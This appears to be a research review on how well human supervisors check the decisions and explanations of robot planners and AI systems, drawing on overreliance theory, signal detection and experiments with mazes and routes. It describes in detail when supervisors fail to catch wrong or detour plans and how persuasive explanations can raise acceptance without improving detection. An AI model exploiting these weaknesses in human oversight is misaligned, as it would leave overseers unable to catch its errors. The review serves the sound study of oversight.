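A supervisor who could check a route in 10 seconds may still not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice that people make, often without noticing, by weighing the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. Engaging can mean solving the task alone or checking the AI's answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes engaging take less effort relative to accepting the AI's answer.

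They don't give an equation, but a simple one shows how the trade-off works. Let V be what a right decision is worth to the supervisor, in the same units as effort. Going along with the robot is worth pV on average. Checking every route, and planning a new one whenever the robot is wrong, is worth V − k − (1 − p)s, assuming the supervisor makes no mistakes. Checking is the better choice when

V > s + k/(1 − p)

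With the figures above, checking the explanation is worthwhile only if a right decision is worth more than 60 + 10/0.1 = 160 seconds of effort. If the explanation took 50 seconds to check, the threshold would be 560 seconds. With no explanation, planning every route from scratch is worthwhile only above 60/0.1 = 600 seconds, so the 50-second explanation would hardly change anyone's behaviour.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, roughly, that explanations made no difference in many experiments because they did little to reduce the effort of checking the AI's answer. In one kind of task, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed calories by ingredient, which people then had to judge and add up.

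The theory predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance more when the task is harder, and that easier explanations will reduce it more than difficult ones. It also predicts that people will overrely less when a right answer pays more. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes. The prediction about pay implies that verifiability isn't the only thing that matters, because the same explanation can work for one supervisor and fail for another who has less at stake. The theory could also explain why most of Spillner and colleagues' participants missed the hidden instruction.

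Supervisors have less reason to check a more reliable robot. If the robot is right 99% of the time, the threshold for a 10-second check rises from 160 to 60 + 10/0.01 = 1,060. The decision to check depends on the supervisor's own estimate of p, so someone who wrongly believes the robot is nearly perfect will check too little.

Someone who skips a check on a very reliable robot may be acting sensibly. Fok and Weld make a similar point with two identical loan applications. An AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a bank officer who follows the advice both times has overrelied once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the officer had reason to expect the AI to do better than the officer would alone.

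The cost-benefit theory would be much less plausible if overreliance stayed the same when checking became much easier or a right answer became much more valuable. But nobody can observe mental effort directly, so a failed prediction might just mean that checking still felt like too much work. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly address this problem by also measuring how much money explanations are worth to people.

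People can overrely on AI less without checking its advice any better. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that force people to think, such as a wait before the explanation appears. People accepted the AI's advice less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right.

### Sensitivity and the readiness to object

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating these two effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments based on uncertain evidence. The theory assumes that every decision gives the supervisor some feeling that something is wrong. This feeling is stronger on average for wrong decisions, but not always, because a correct route can look stranger than a wrong one. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average feeling for wrong decisions and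 the average for correct ones, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is how strong the feeling has to be before the supervisor rejects the decision.

If H is the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher c means that the supervisor is slower to object.

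Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions and 10 are wrong. A suspicious supervisor catches 60% of the wrong decisions and raises false alarms on 20% of the right ones, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. Now suppose the supervisor becomes more trusting but no better or worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

| | Suspicious | Trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
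| Right decisions rejected, out of 90 | 18 | 8 |
| Correct judgments, out of 100 | 78 | 86 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The trusting supervisor makes 8 more correct judgments but lets 2 more wrong decisions through. Total accuracy can therefore improve while oversight gets worse. A supervisor who accepts every decision judges 90 correctly but catches none of the wrong ones.

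Which supervisor is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The trusting one raises 10 fewer false alarms but misses 2 more errors, so the suspicious one is better if a missed error is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. It probably is when medicine goes to the wrong ward, but perhaps not when a detour wastes four moves. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion at this level of sensitivity is about 2.0, and a supervisor using it would catch only about 7% of the wrong decisions.

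Counting only the errors people catch would be just as misleading, since a supervisor who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of how well people check include true but surprising statements, and score people on not rejecting them.

In these terms, an explanation helps people check decisions if it raises d′, whereas one that only shifts c makes them more or less inclined to agree. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift in c. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with the AI's help but without a recommendation. Sensitivity (d′) and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between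 the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criterion (c) fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same criterion. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, so the results don't show how many of the AI's mistakes people would have missed.

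Signal detection works less well when errors are rare. With only 10 wrong decisions, a supervisor could easily catch six one week and four the next by chance. If they catch all 10, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 10.5/11, or about 95%. The formula for d′ also assumes that the feeling varies equally for right and wrong decisions, but Wixted (2026) says in *Signal Detection Theory* that this is often untrue. The assumption seems especially doubtful when the wrong decisions mix obvious errors, which give strong evidence, with detours, which may give none, so it would be safer to measure the two separately.

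Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the theory to unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones, and note that this requires choosing a standard of fairness. Detours also require a standard. Rejecting a longer route to the ward is a false alarm if the hospital accepts any route that gets there, but correctly catches an error if the hospital wants the shortest one.

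One fairly strong prediction of the theory is that if a hospital merely tells its supervisors to be more suspicious, catches and false alarms should rise together along a curve set by d′. If only catches rose, that would count against the theory, unless the supervisors had also started to look more carefully. But the theory doesn't predict which explanations will raise d′, so it is more useful for testing the other accounts than for replacing them.

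### How much an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from the decision that the explanation is supposed to improve. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state of the world, and always takes the action with the best expected result. If u(a, s) is the payoff from action a in state s, the best average payoff with information V is

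R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the best average payoff without it.

In the earlier case, corridor B is as likely to be blocked as clear. Trying B takes 16 moves on average and A takes 14, so a supervisor who knows nothing more should accept A. A supervisor who learns whether B is clear can choose B when it is, which takes 10 moves, and A when it isn't, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12. The information saves 2 moves on average. If B is blocked nine times out of ten, the average with this information is 13.6 moves, so even a perfectly clear explanation can save at most 0.4 moves on average.

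Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the AI's answer and everything the AI based it on. The program computes the explanation from that same information, so it adds nothing new. Real people benefit because they overlook patterns in the information or find them hard to use, and an explanation may reduce the effort.

The hospital supervisor's case is different because the floor plan doesn't show the robot's laser readings. A message that there is a bed in B gives the supervisor new information, which would be valuable even to an ideal decision-maker. The same is true of a cost table that contains records the supervisor has never seen.

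An explanation can also be informative but useless if it contains only what people would have worked out anyway. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation beyond the information already in people's unaided decisions. They compare this possible gain with the actual change in people's accuracy.

They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation, including some that experts wrote, changed average accuracy by more than about 2 points. The analysis suggests that explanations helped with the hotel reviews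 because people's unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement, which left much for explanations to add. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments lacked.

However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as the real highlights did. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, so most of the gain from the real highlights may not have come from the information in them. Fok and Weld point out that in experiments like this one, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who could therefore improve just by trusting it more. In signal detection terms, the highlights may have shifted people's criterion for accepting the AI's answer. That would not help them catch the AI's mistakes, and could make them miss more.

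Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. A warning that the AI is unreliable on certain cases doesn't let a person confirm any particular answer, but it can lead them to use their own knowledge where it is better. This seems right, but the hotel-review experiment is a weaker counterexample. Fok and Weld's claim is about whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, and they list that experiment among their 21 failures. An explanation can raise people's accuracy by 10 points without meeting that standard.

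The upper limit is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it if its assumptions hold. Experiments can still test whether it is a useful guide. Designers would have little reason to calculate it if explanations with high potential regularly failed, or if explanations with almost none regularly worked. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure on the book and beer reviews, but they ran it when the results were already known. Their estimates also depend partly on how they grouped similar texts. They had to group them because an ideal decision-maker who had seen each review only once, with its label, would appear to know every answer.

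### Predictions for three explanations

Suppose the supervisor gets one of three explanations for the robot's choice of A: the planner's cost table for A and B, a heat map marking the laser readings that most influenced a learned policy, or a fluent paragraph from a language model about why A is sensible.

| | Cost table | Heat map | Fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifiability** | Helps people check the totals and compare the listed routes | Rarely helps, unless the marked area is plainly irrelevant | Helps only if it contains a claim that people can check, such as a bed at a named door |
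| **Effort and stakes** | Helps most when the building is complicated and a wrong route matters | Makes little difference, since people still have to assess the route | Helps if it is short and easy to check, but not if checking it takes as long as planning a route |
| **Signal detection** | Raises d′ if wrong choices produce odd figures | Mostly shifts c, unless the marks look different when the policy is wrong | Mostly shifts c towards acceptance if it is equally persuasive for right and wrong choices |
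| **Decision theory** | Has high potential if the figures are new to the supervisor | Has some potential if people struggle with the task unaided | Has potential only if its content differs between right and wrong choices |

The entries for signal detection depend on an assumption about how people respond that isn't part of the theory. The accounts differ most clearly on the heat map. Fok and Weld would expect it to fail in most cases, while Guo and colleagues would first find out how well supervisors do without it. An experiment could distinguish between these two accounts by using a task that people find hard and an AI that is no more accurate than they are, so that trusting the AI more would not by itself raise their scores.

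If supervisors ignored a cost table, that would count against the verifiability theory but not necessarily against the cost-benefit theory, which predicts that they would check more if wrong routes had consequences for them. For explanations written as a paragraph, it is important to compare those written for right decisions with those written for wrong ones. If a language model can defend corridor A just as convincingly when corridor B is the clear one, its defence doesn't help the supervisor choose between them.

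Under all four theories, the out-of-date risk figure is hard to catch, because checking it takes a lot of work and the table would look the same if the figure were correct.

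## Experiments on judging the plans of automated planners

Planners look promising under most of these theories because they can give a supervisor facts and costs to check. But researchers have tested this on people only a few times, and most of the experiments included few or no bad plans. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people can understand a good plan than about whether they would reject a bad one.

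### Correcting a faulty map

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues ran two experiments on model reconciliation, in which an explanation corrects a person's beliefs about the world until a robot's plan makes sense to them. In the scenario, a rescue robot in a damaged building had an up-to-date map of the rubble, while its human commander had only the original floor plan.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot's role and each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked and mostly listed every difference between the two maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete, like the ones the program produces. Some people also compared the route's cost with that of other routes without being asked.

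In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. They saw the robot's route drawn on their own map, which they knew might be wrong, and had to say whether the route was the best one or merely one that worked. Before answering, they could ask for an explanation, which usually consisted of corrections to their map. There were three main variants.

| Variant | Corrections it gives | Answer that counted as right |
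|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete | The fewest that make the route the best one on the person's map | "Best" |
| Full | Every difference between the maps | "Best" |
| Plan-only | Only those that concern steps of the route itself | "Best" where these corrections prove it, otherwise "works" |

People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly, whichever variant they got. Chakraborti and colleagues write that they were "overwhelmingly" able to do so, but show the share for each variant only in a chart, without stating the percentages.

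The plan-only variant gives the most informative result. With the other two, the right answer was always "best", so anyone who assumed that an explained route must be the best one would have scored full marks. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the plan-only corrections didn't show whether a shorter route existed, and people generally answered only that the route worked. This is encouraging because it suggests they were reading the corrections. But the robot's route was in fact the best one in those cases too, so people had drawn the right conclusion from the map they had without having to catch a bad route.

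A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and requesting an explanation took away 5. Someone who requested all 12 explanations and got every answer right would finish with 12 × 50 − 12 × 5 = 540 points, still enough for the top bonus. Yet when the robot's route was not the best one on their own map, and so should have looked odd, people skipped the explanation about 40% of the time. They also requested one about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their map. Noticing that a route needs explaining takes more work than reading the explanation, because people have to find the best route themselves.

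Researchers call a route that looks best on the person's map an explicable plan, and a planner can choose one deliberately to avoid confusing people. But an explicable plan can be a detour in the real building, and these were the routes people questioned least. A supervisor who approves whatever looks familiar will approve these detours too. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* shows why designers might still choose such plans for robots that work beside people. In that 2018 experiment, 14 people predicted the order of a robot's tasks better, and completed more of their joint tasks, when the planner favoured predictable plans over optimal ones. Twelve of the 14 preferred the predictable robot.

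The rescue experiment lacked several things that matter for oversight. The game set a 400-point penalty for approving a route the robot could not follow, but the robot could follow every route. Every correction was true, so nobody faced anything like the hospital's out-of-date closure notice. The reported shares cover only people who had asked for an explanation, and no comparison group judged the same routes without one, so it isn't clear how much the corrections helped. The explanations also assume that the robot's plan is optimal, an assumption that *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* calls troublesome.

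Some of the success may also have come from drawing the corrections on a map. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared pictures with text for explanations of this kind and found that people understood the pictures better on average. *Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019) found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions, even over others that the theory treats as equivalent, though this finding is about preference, not accuracy.

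### A planner against a language model

The most direct comparison between a planner and a deep-learning model is the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, whose results on explanations and trust came up earlier. Its 30 participants each judged two plans from Fast Downward, a conventional planner, and two from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. In each task, a robot with two grippers had to carry balls between rooms. Participants accepted or rejected the plan, with a bonus for being right.

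| | Plans that were right | When people judged | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | All | Before learning whether the plan was right | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o alone | Half | Before learning whether the plan was right | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | Half | After reading an explanation that said so | 1.76 |

This does not show that people judge planners better, or that explanations let a language model catch up.

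The planner's plans were all correct, and half of GPT-4o's were. If people accept a correct plan with probability a and reject a wrong one with probability b, their expected score is 2a for the planner and a + b for GPT-4o. Scores of 1.76 and 1.52 then give a = 0.88 and b = 0.64. So the whole gap would appear if people treated the two systems identically but were better at accepting correct plans than at rejecting wrong ones. Someone who accepted every plan would have scored 2 with the planner and 1 with GPT-4o.

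The explanations disclosed whether the plan was correct. In a typical one, written by hand, the researchers stated that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. The higher score therefore combines the effect of being told the answer with any effect of being shown where the plan fails.

Chen and colleagues also made a mistake in their statistics. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two scores and normally leaves out anyone whose scores are equal. For the planner against GPT-4o alone, they report Z = −4.31 and p = 0.071, but that Z would give a p of about 0.00002. Their values for GPT-4o with and without explanations, Z = −4.59 and p = 0.020, don't match either. The average scores fit 29 people rather than 30, and counting all 29, including those with equal scores, gives the reported Z values. Leaving out the people with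 equal scores gives about −1.81 and −2.33, which match the reported p values. So the p values are probably right, but the Z values and the very large effect sizes based on them are wrong.

The same figures imply that 8 people scored better with explanations, 1 scored worse and 20 scored the same. With the planner rather than GPT-4o alone, 9 scored better, 3 scored worse and 17 scored the same, so the difference between the two systems is not statistically significant. The effect of explanations, with a p-value of 0.020, is significant at the 0.05 threshold. But the study made three comparisons of accuracy, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.017, which the effect narrowly fails to meet.

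The finding about trust is better supported. On a 7-point scale, average trust in the planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 after people learned whether the plan was right, while average trust in GPT-4o fell from 3.97 to 3.85. Participants knew the systems only by letters, so they were presumably responding to the plans and feedback rather than to either technology's reputation. Telling people what is wrong with a plan probably also helps them judge it, though they still misjudged about 7 of 58 plans.

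But the study can't show whether a planner's readable goals and costs help people, because participants never saw them. Both systems' plans appeared as lists of steps in plain English. The wrong plans either broke a rule or failed to reach the goal, so participants had no needlessly long plans to find.

### Showing how the search works

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed people how the planner searched for a path. They designed six levels of display. Level 0 showed only the finished path, and each higher level added more of the search. They dropped Level 0 from the experiment because trial sessions that included it ran too long. Forty staff and students at Delft University of Technology, none of them experts in path planning, worked through the other five levels.

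Each participant studied one of two algorithms. Theta\* searches a grid for a path that can run at any angle, and it always returns the same path for the same map. Informed RRT\* scatters random points and links them into a tree of possible paths, so its result can change from one run to the next. Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the path changed. At every level, they answered the same eight questions about the algorithm and rated their confidence.

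| Level | What the display adds | Correct answers, Theta\* | Correct answers, Informed RRT\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The area the path may use | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | The grid or the random points | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | The points the search explored | 44% | 57% |
| 4 | The tree of paths it considered | 49% | 61% |
| 5 | An animation of the search | 54% | 63% |

Two questions were true-or-false and the others had four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 31% right. The Theta\* group started at roughly 31% and ended with just over half right. Only the larger gains were statistically significant, from Level 1 to Level 5 for both algorithms and from Level 1 to Level 4 for Theta\*. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times, and there was no comparison group that answered them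 five times at a single level.

Some levels confused people. At Level 2, people studying Theta\* saw a grid and expected the path to follow its lines, but it did not. At Levels 4 and 5, the display drew the search points as whole grid cells, and some people who had correctly described them as points changed their answers. The Level 5 animation seemed to jump around the map, so some concluded that Theta\* searches at random, but it always continues from the point with the lowest estimated cost. Zou and Borst suggest that a written or spoken explanation of this rule would help, which seems right because the animation showed what the search did next but not why.

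Confidence also rose. For Theta\*, average confidence went from about 59 to 75 out of 100, and people became more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Surprisingly, the random algorithm was easier to understand, because its changing points revealed its strategy, while the regular behaviour of Theta\* gave people fewer clues.

The experiment tested knowledge of the algorithm and did not ask anyone to find a bad path. In the closest question, participants had to say whether the algorithm always finds the shortest path. Some wrongly said that Theta\* does, because its paths looked almost straight. A small detour is hard to see even when the whole route is on the screen. The display let people click on another explored point and see how much longer a path through it would be, which is close to what the hospital supervisor needs, but participants rated cost figures as less useful than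 the other elements. Zou and Borst point out that length was already visible on the map, and expect the figures to matter more for costs such as fuel or risk.

### Explanations people rate highly

Experiments on driving planners have mostly measured people's opinions of explanations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the program CEMA. To explain a lane change, CEMA simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued from a point before the manoeuvre, then compares the runs in which the car changed lanes with those in which it did not. If the lane change mainly shortens the journey, CEMA gives that as the purpose. It also looks for actions by other vehicles that tend to occur with the lane change, such as the car ahead slowing down to turn.

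Fifty-four people wrote their own explanations of four driving scenes, and 200 others rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a 5-point scale. The human explanations averaged 0.16 points lower than CEMA's. This difference was not significant overall, but it was significant among raters who did not see CEMA's explanations in bold. People who filled in a trust questionnaire after reading explanations scored 0.11 points higher than those who filled it in beforehand.

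These are respectable results for a program that has to explain a complicated scene in one sentence. But the people who wrote the human explanations had only watched a video and knew nothing about the planner's calculations, so CEMA's similar ratings show only that its explanations are plausible. The evidence that they are correct comes from a separate comparison with experts' accounts of the same scenes. The study also included no bad manoeuvres, so it can't show whether the extra trust would have been a mistake when the car was wrong.

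A larger follow-up, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), tested which kinds of explanation people prefer. Across 14 scenes, 54 people wrote explanations and 382 rated them. Explanations answering a question about the car's purpose scored higher than those answering a question about what would have changed its behaviour. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better and more trustworthy people found it. This was true whether or not the writers had been thinking of a self-driving car.

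The wording of the questions suggests that this result doesn't count against contrastive explanations. The "purpose" question was itself contrastive, since it asked why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal". The other question asked people to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. Such descriptions are useful for predicting what the car will do next, but the question didn't quite ask for an explanation, which may be why the answers were less satisfying as explanations.

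A stated purpose can also be hard to use for checking a decision. One explanation, rated 4.8 out of 5, was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe. This is a sensible reason to stop at a crossing, but the same explanation could be given for a car that stopped for far too long. Likewise, "to deliver the medicine" applies to taking either hospital corridor, so a supervisor judging the choice needs to know how corridor A serves that purpose better than corridor B.

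*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) tested automatically generated contrastive explanations of robots' plans on 100 people and found that the explanations increased understanding and trust while reducing mental effort. Understanding a robot's plans should make bad ones easier to spot, but that needs its own test. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) went beyond ratings by measuring whether explanations helped predict a car's goal and next action, but a language model made the predictions, so the results may not carry over to people.

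### Separating the explanation from the system's accuracy

Few experiments seem to have compared a planner with a learned policy on the same task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared trust in a language model and a conventional planner on formal planning problems. Research on learned policies usually leaves planners out. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), for example, included no planner. It showed people how a neural network acts in situations where the choice of action matters most, which helped them decide whether to deploy the network and when to take over from it.

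A fair comparison would have to keep the decisions the same and change only the explanations. Suppose researchers run a planner and a learned policy on several hundred hospital trips, keep the trips where both chose the same corridor, and select equal numbers of correct choices, obvious errors and detours. Every participant sees the same routes on the same floor plan, but some get the planner's cost table, some get a heat map from the learned policy, and some get no explanation. Since the decisions are identical, a difference in how often participants catch errors or raise false alarms can't come from one system being more accurate.

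The planner and the policy may make the same decision for different reasons. On a trip when B is clear, the planner may choose A because of an out-of-date notice, while the policy chooses A because it turns left by default. If people catch more of the planner's mistakes, that could be because cost tables are easier to check or because out-of-date notices are easier to recognise than faulty defaults. The researchers would need to record why each system went wrong and, as far as possible, compare results for mistakes with the same cause. No such experiment can fully match the causes, because planners and neural networks fail in different ways.

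The rest of the design follows from the problems with the existing studies. Participants should judge every plan before they learn whether it was right, and no explanation should state the verdict. Some participants should get an explanation taken from a different trip, to show whether people are more likely to accept a plan just because it comes with an explanation. It would also help to tell some participants that the planner's explanation came from a neural network, and others that the neural network's explanation came from the planner, in case they react to the label.

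Parts of this design already exist. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) had people predict a simulated car's behaviour first without an explanation and then with one, in one of four formats. This allows a comparison within each person, though practice could also improve the second set of predictions. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) let people choose whether to monitor a robot. Offering that choice would show whether an explanation makes people check less often, as well as how well they check.

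The experiment would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. Chen and colleagues had about 30 judgments of wrong plans for each kind of explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, researchers would need about 150, and more if each person made several of them.

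## Experiments on obvious errors and hidden detours

A supervisor can reject an invalid plan by finding one bad step, such as a move through a wall. If every step is valid, the supervisor can still show that the plan takes a detour by finding one shorter route. Confirming that a route is the shortest takes far more work, because the supervisor has to rule out every alternative. An open floor of 10 by 10 squares has 48,620 equally short routes between opposite corners, not counting longer ones. If a supervisor gives up looking for a shorter route, one may still exist that is hard to find.

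### Proving that no route is shorter

A program can supply a proof that is much easier to check. It labels every open square on the floor plan with its distance to the goal in moves, so the goal gets 0. The supervisor, or a second program, then checks that the labels of neighbouring open squares never differ by more than 1. If the labels pass, no single move can lower the label by more than 1. A robot that starts on a square labelled 14 therefore needs at least 14 moves to reach the goal, so a 14-move route is as short as possible. This minimum holds even if the program measured the distances wrongly, because labels that pass the check and give the goal 0 can't exceed the true distances.

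Suppose the hospital robot starts where corridors A and B split, the corridors meet again only at the ward, and a bed is on the fifth square of B.

| | Labels along A, from start to ward | Labels along B, from start to ward |
|---|---|---|
| **B blocked** | 14, 13, 12, 11 … 1, 0 | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, bed, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| **B open** | 10, 11, 12, 11, 10 … 1, 0 | 10, 9, 8, 7 … 1, 0 |

With the bed in place, the labels rise along the first part of B, because a robot that goes in has to come back out. The labels of neighbouring squares always differ by 1. The squares labelled 18 and 4 don't count as neighbours, since the bed is between them. The labels pass the check, and A is the shortest route.

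If a porter moves the bed, the fifth square needs a label within 1 of both 18 and 4. No such number exists, so the old labels fail at the place where the shorter route has opened up. The new labels pass and put 10 at the start, so A is 4 moves too long. A's first two moves take the robot from 10 up to 12, and each wastes two moves, one to climb and one to come back down. With the right labels, a person can therefore point to the bad steps in a detour.

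The same check works when moves have different costs. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, use its mathematical basis to explain driving routes. If w(u, v) is the time it takes to drive from junction u to junction v, the labels π have to satisfy

π(u) − π(v) ≤ w(u, v)

on every stretch of road, and the two sides have to be equal on each stretch of the fastest route. In other words, driving for a minute can never bring the car more than a minute closer to its destination, and on the fastest route it always brings it exactly that much closer.

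The proof assumes the map is correct, so every check would still pass with the out-of-date closure notice. But the jump from 18 to 4 shows the supervisor which obstacle the detour depends on, and so which fact to confirm. None of the experiments below gave people labels of this kind.

### Errors that one step gives away

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit theory on mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. People recruited online had to identify that exit with help from a simulated AI. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Six people tried the mazes beforehand without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one of them failed.

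The AI was right on 80% of the mazes. People working alone in pilot tests were right on 83.5%, so participants had little to gain by following the AI blindly. After practising with feedback, participants worked without feedback on either 30 easy and medium mazes or 15 hard ones. The AI gave wrong advice on 6 of the 30 and 3 of the 15. Whenever it was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall. The researchers varied how much of the AI's path people saw.

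| What people saw besides the answer | What gave a wrong path away | Overreliance compared with seeing the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") | One of the moves went through a wall | No clear difference at any difficulty |
| Highlighted path | The line crossed a wall | No clear difference in easy or medium mazes, lower in hard ones |
| Highlighted path that stopped at the wall | The line never reached the exit | Lower in hard mazes, the only ones tested |
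| Highlighted path that changed colour at the wall | The rest of the line was blue | 0% in hard mazes, the only ones tested |

Apart from the 0%, Vasconcelos and colleagues show the percentages only in charts, but they report estimates from their statistical model. In hard mazes, highlights reduced acceptance of wrong answers by an estimated 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. If the units are log-odds, as they probably are, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the highlights. In medium mazes, the estimate was 0.92. The interval, from −0.31 to 2.08, includes zero, but highlights may well have helped there too. Highlights also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes, which suggests that people weren't simply rejecting more of the AI's answers.

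The 0% comes from only 15 people, who saw the path that changed colour and rejected all 45 wrong answers (3 each). A true rate of several percent could easily produce the same result. A more important limitation is that a program that turns the line blue at a wall has already found the error and could have withheld the answer. This part of the experiment shows that people act on a clear warning, but not whether they can check a route themselves.

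As the theory predicts, overreliance fell when a right answer paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent, and highlights still reduced it. In another experiment, people chose between full pay with only the AI's answer and lower pay with an explanation as well. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlights than for written directions, a difference of roughly two cents.

The researchers had first tried to test the theory with questions about Wikipedia passages, where the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped early because the effect didn't seem large. They attributed this to people being able to skim even the longer passages for keywords, so the highlights saved them little work. This fits the theory, but it also means the clearest evidence comes from a task the researchers picked because checking an answer is much quicker than searching for one. In *AI Overreliance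 Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few ways to produce explanations that people can check that much faster than they can do the task.

Difficulty can also make explanations less effective. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations based on input features reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The two results are probably compatible. A highlighted path contains everything a person needs to check it, however large the maze. But people usually have to compare a highlighted feature with what they already know, and on a hard decision they may not know enough.

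Choosing an exit in these mazes is very different from judging a detour. Only one exit was reachable, so every wrong path was invalid and length didn't matter. Following a highlighted detour to the end would show only that it was valid, just as tracing corridor A on the floor plan does. Highlights might even make people more confident in a detour, since it would pass the only check they could make. Researchers could test this by opening several exits and asking for the nearest one, as in the example that Fok and Weld discuss.

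In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, participants directed a simulated car through a city of seven by seven blocks, with roadblocks that left a single best route. At each junction, they saw a small map, a suggested direction and an explanation. About 30% of the time, the suggestion was the opposite of the best direction, and following it led to a roadblock or a much slower route.

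The explanation was a sentence, a feature map that coloured parts of the view ahead, or a decision tree with the relevant branch highlighted. In the first experiment, 30 people used all three. They accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with feature maps, and they liked sentences best. Decision trees were the slowest to read and the least popular, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them, perhaps because a tree makes it easier to see what went wrong last time. People who preferred one format did not do better with it.

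A second experiment, with 60 people, tested a program that chose the format to suit each person. A neural network predicted which way the participant would turn. If a mistake seemed likely, the program favoured the format that had worked best for that person. Otherwise, it favoured the one they liked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions this way than with formats chosen at random or purely by preference. The method did no better than always using sentences, though only 12 people took part in that comparison.

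These results are weaker evidence of how people judge routes than the task suggests, because the researchers had taught participants how to recognise bad advice. Participants learned that if an explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio, the suggestion was wrong and they should do the opposite. If it said only that this was the shortest path to the goal, the suggestion was right. But a real planner with an out-of-date map would also describe a detour as the shortest path. The first experiment used only six possible sentences, and some people found it easier to memorise the good ones than to apply the rule, so the researchers used 47 in the second.

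The study measures how easily people spot a known warning sign in different formats. Its results could be useful to a supervisor who knows, for instance, that a learned policy goes wrong when it responds to the sky, but they don't help with a detour whose explanation contains nothing odd.

### Poor choices that look reasonable

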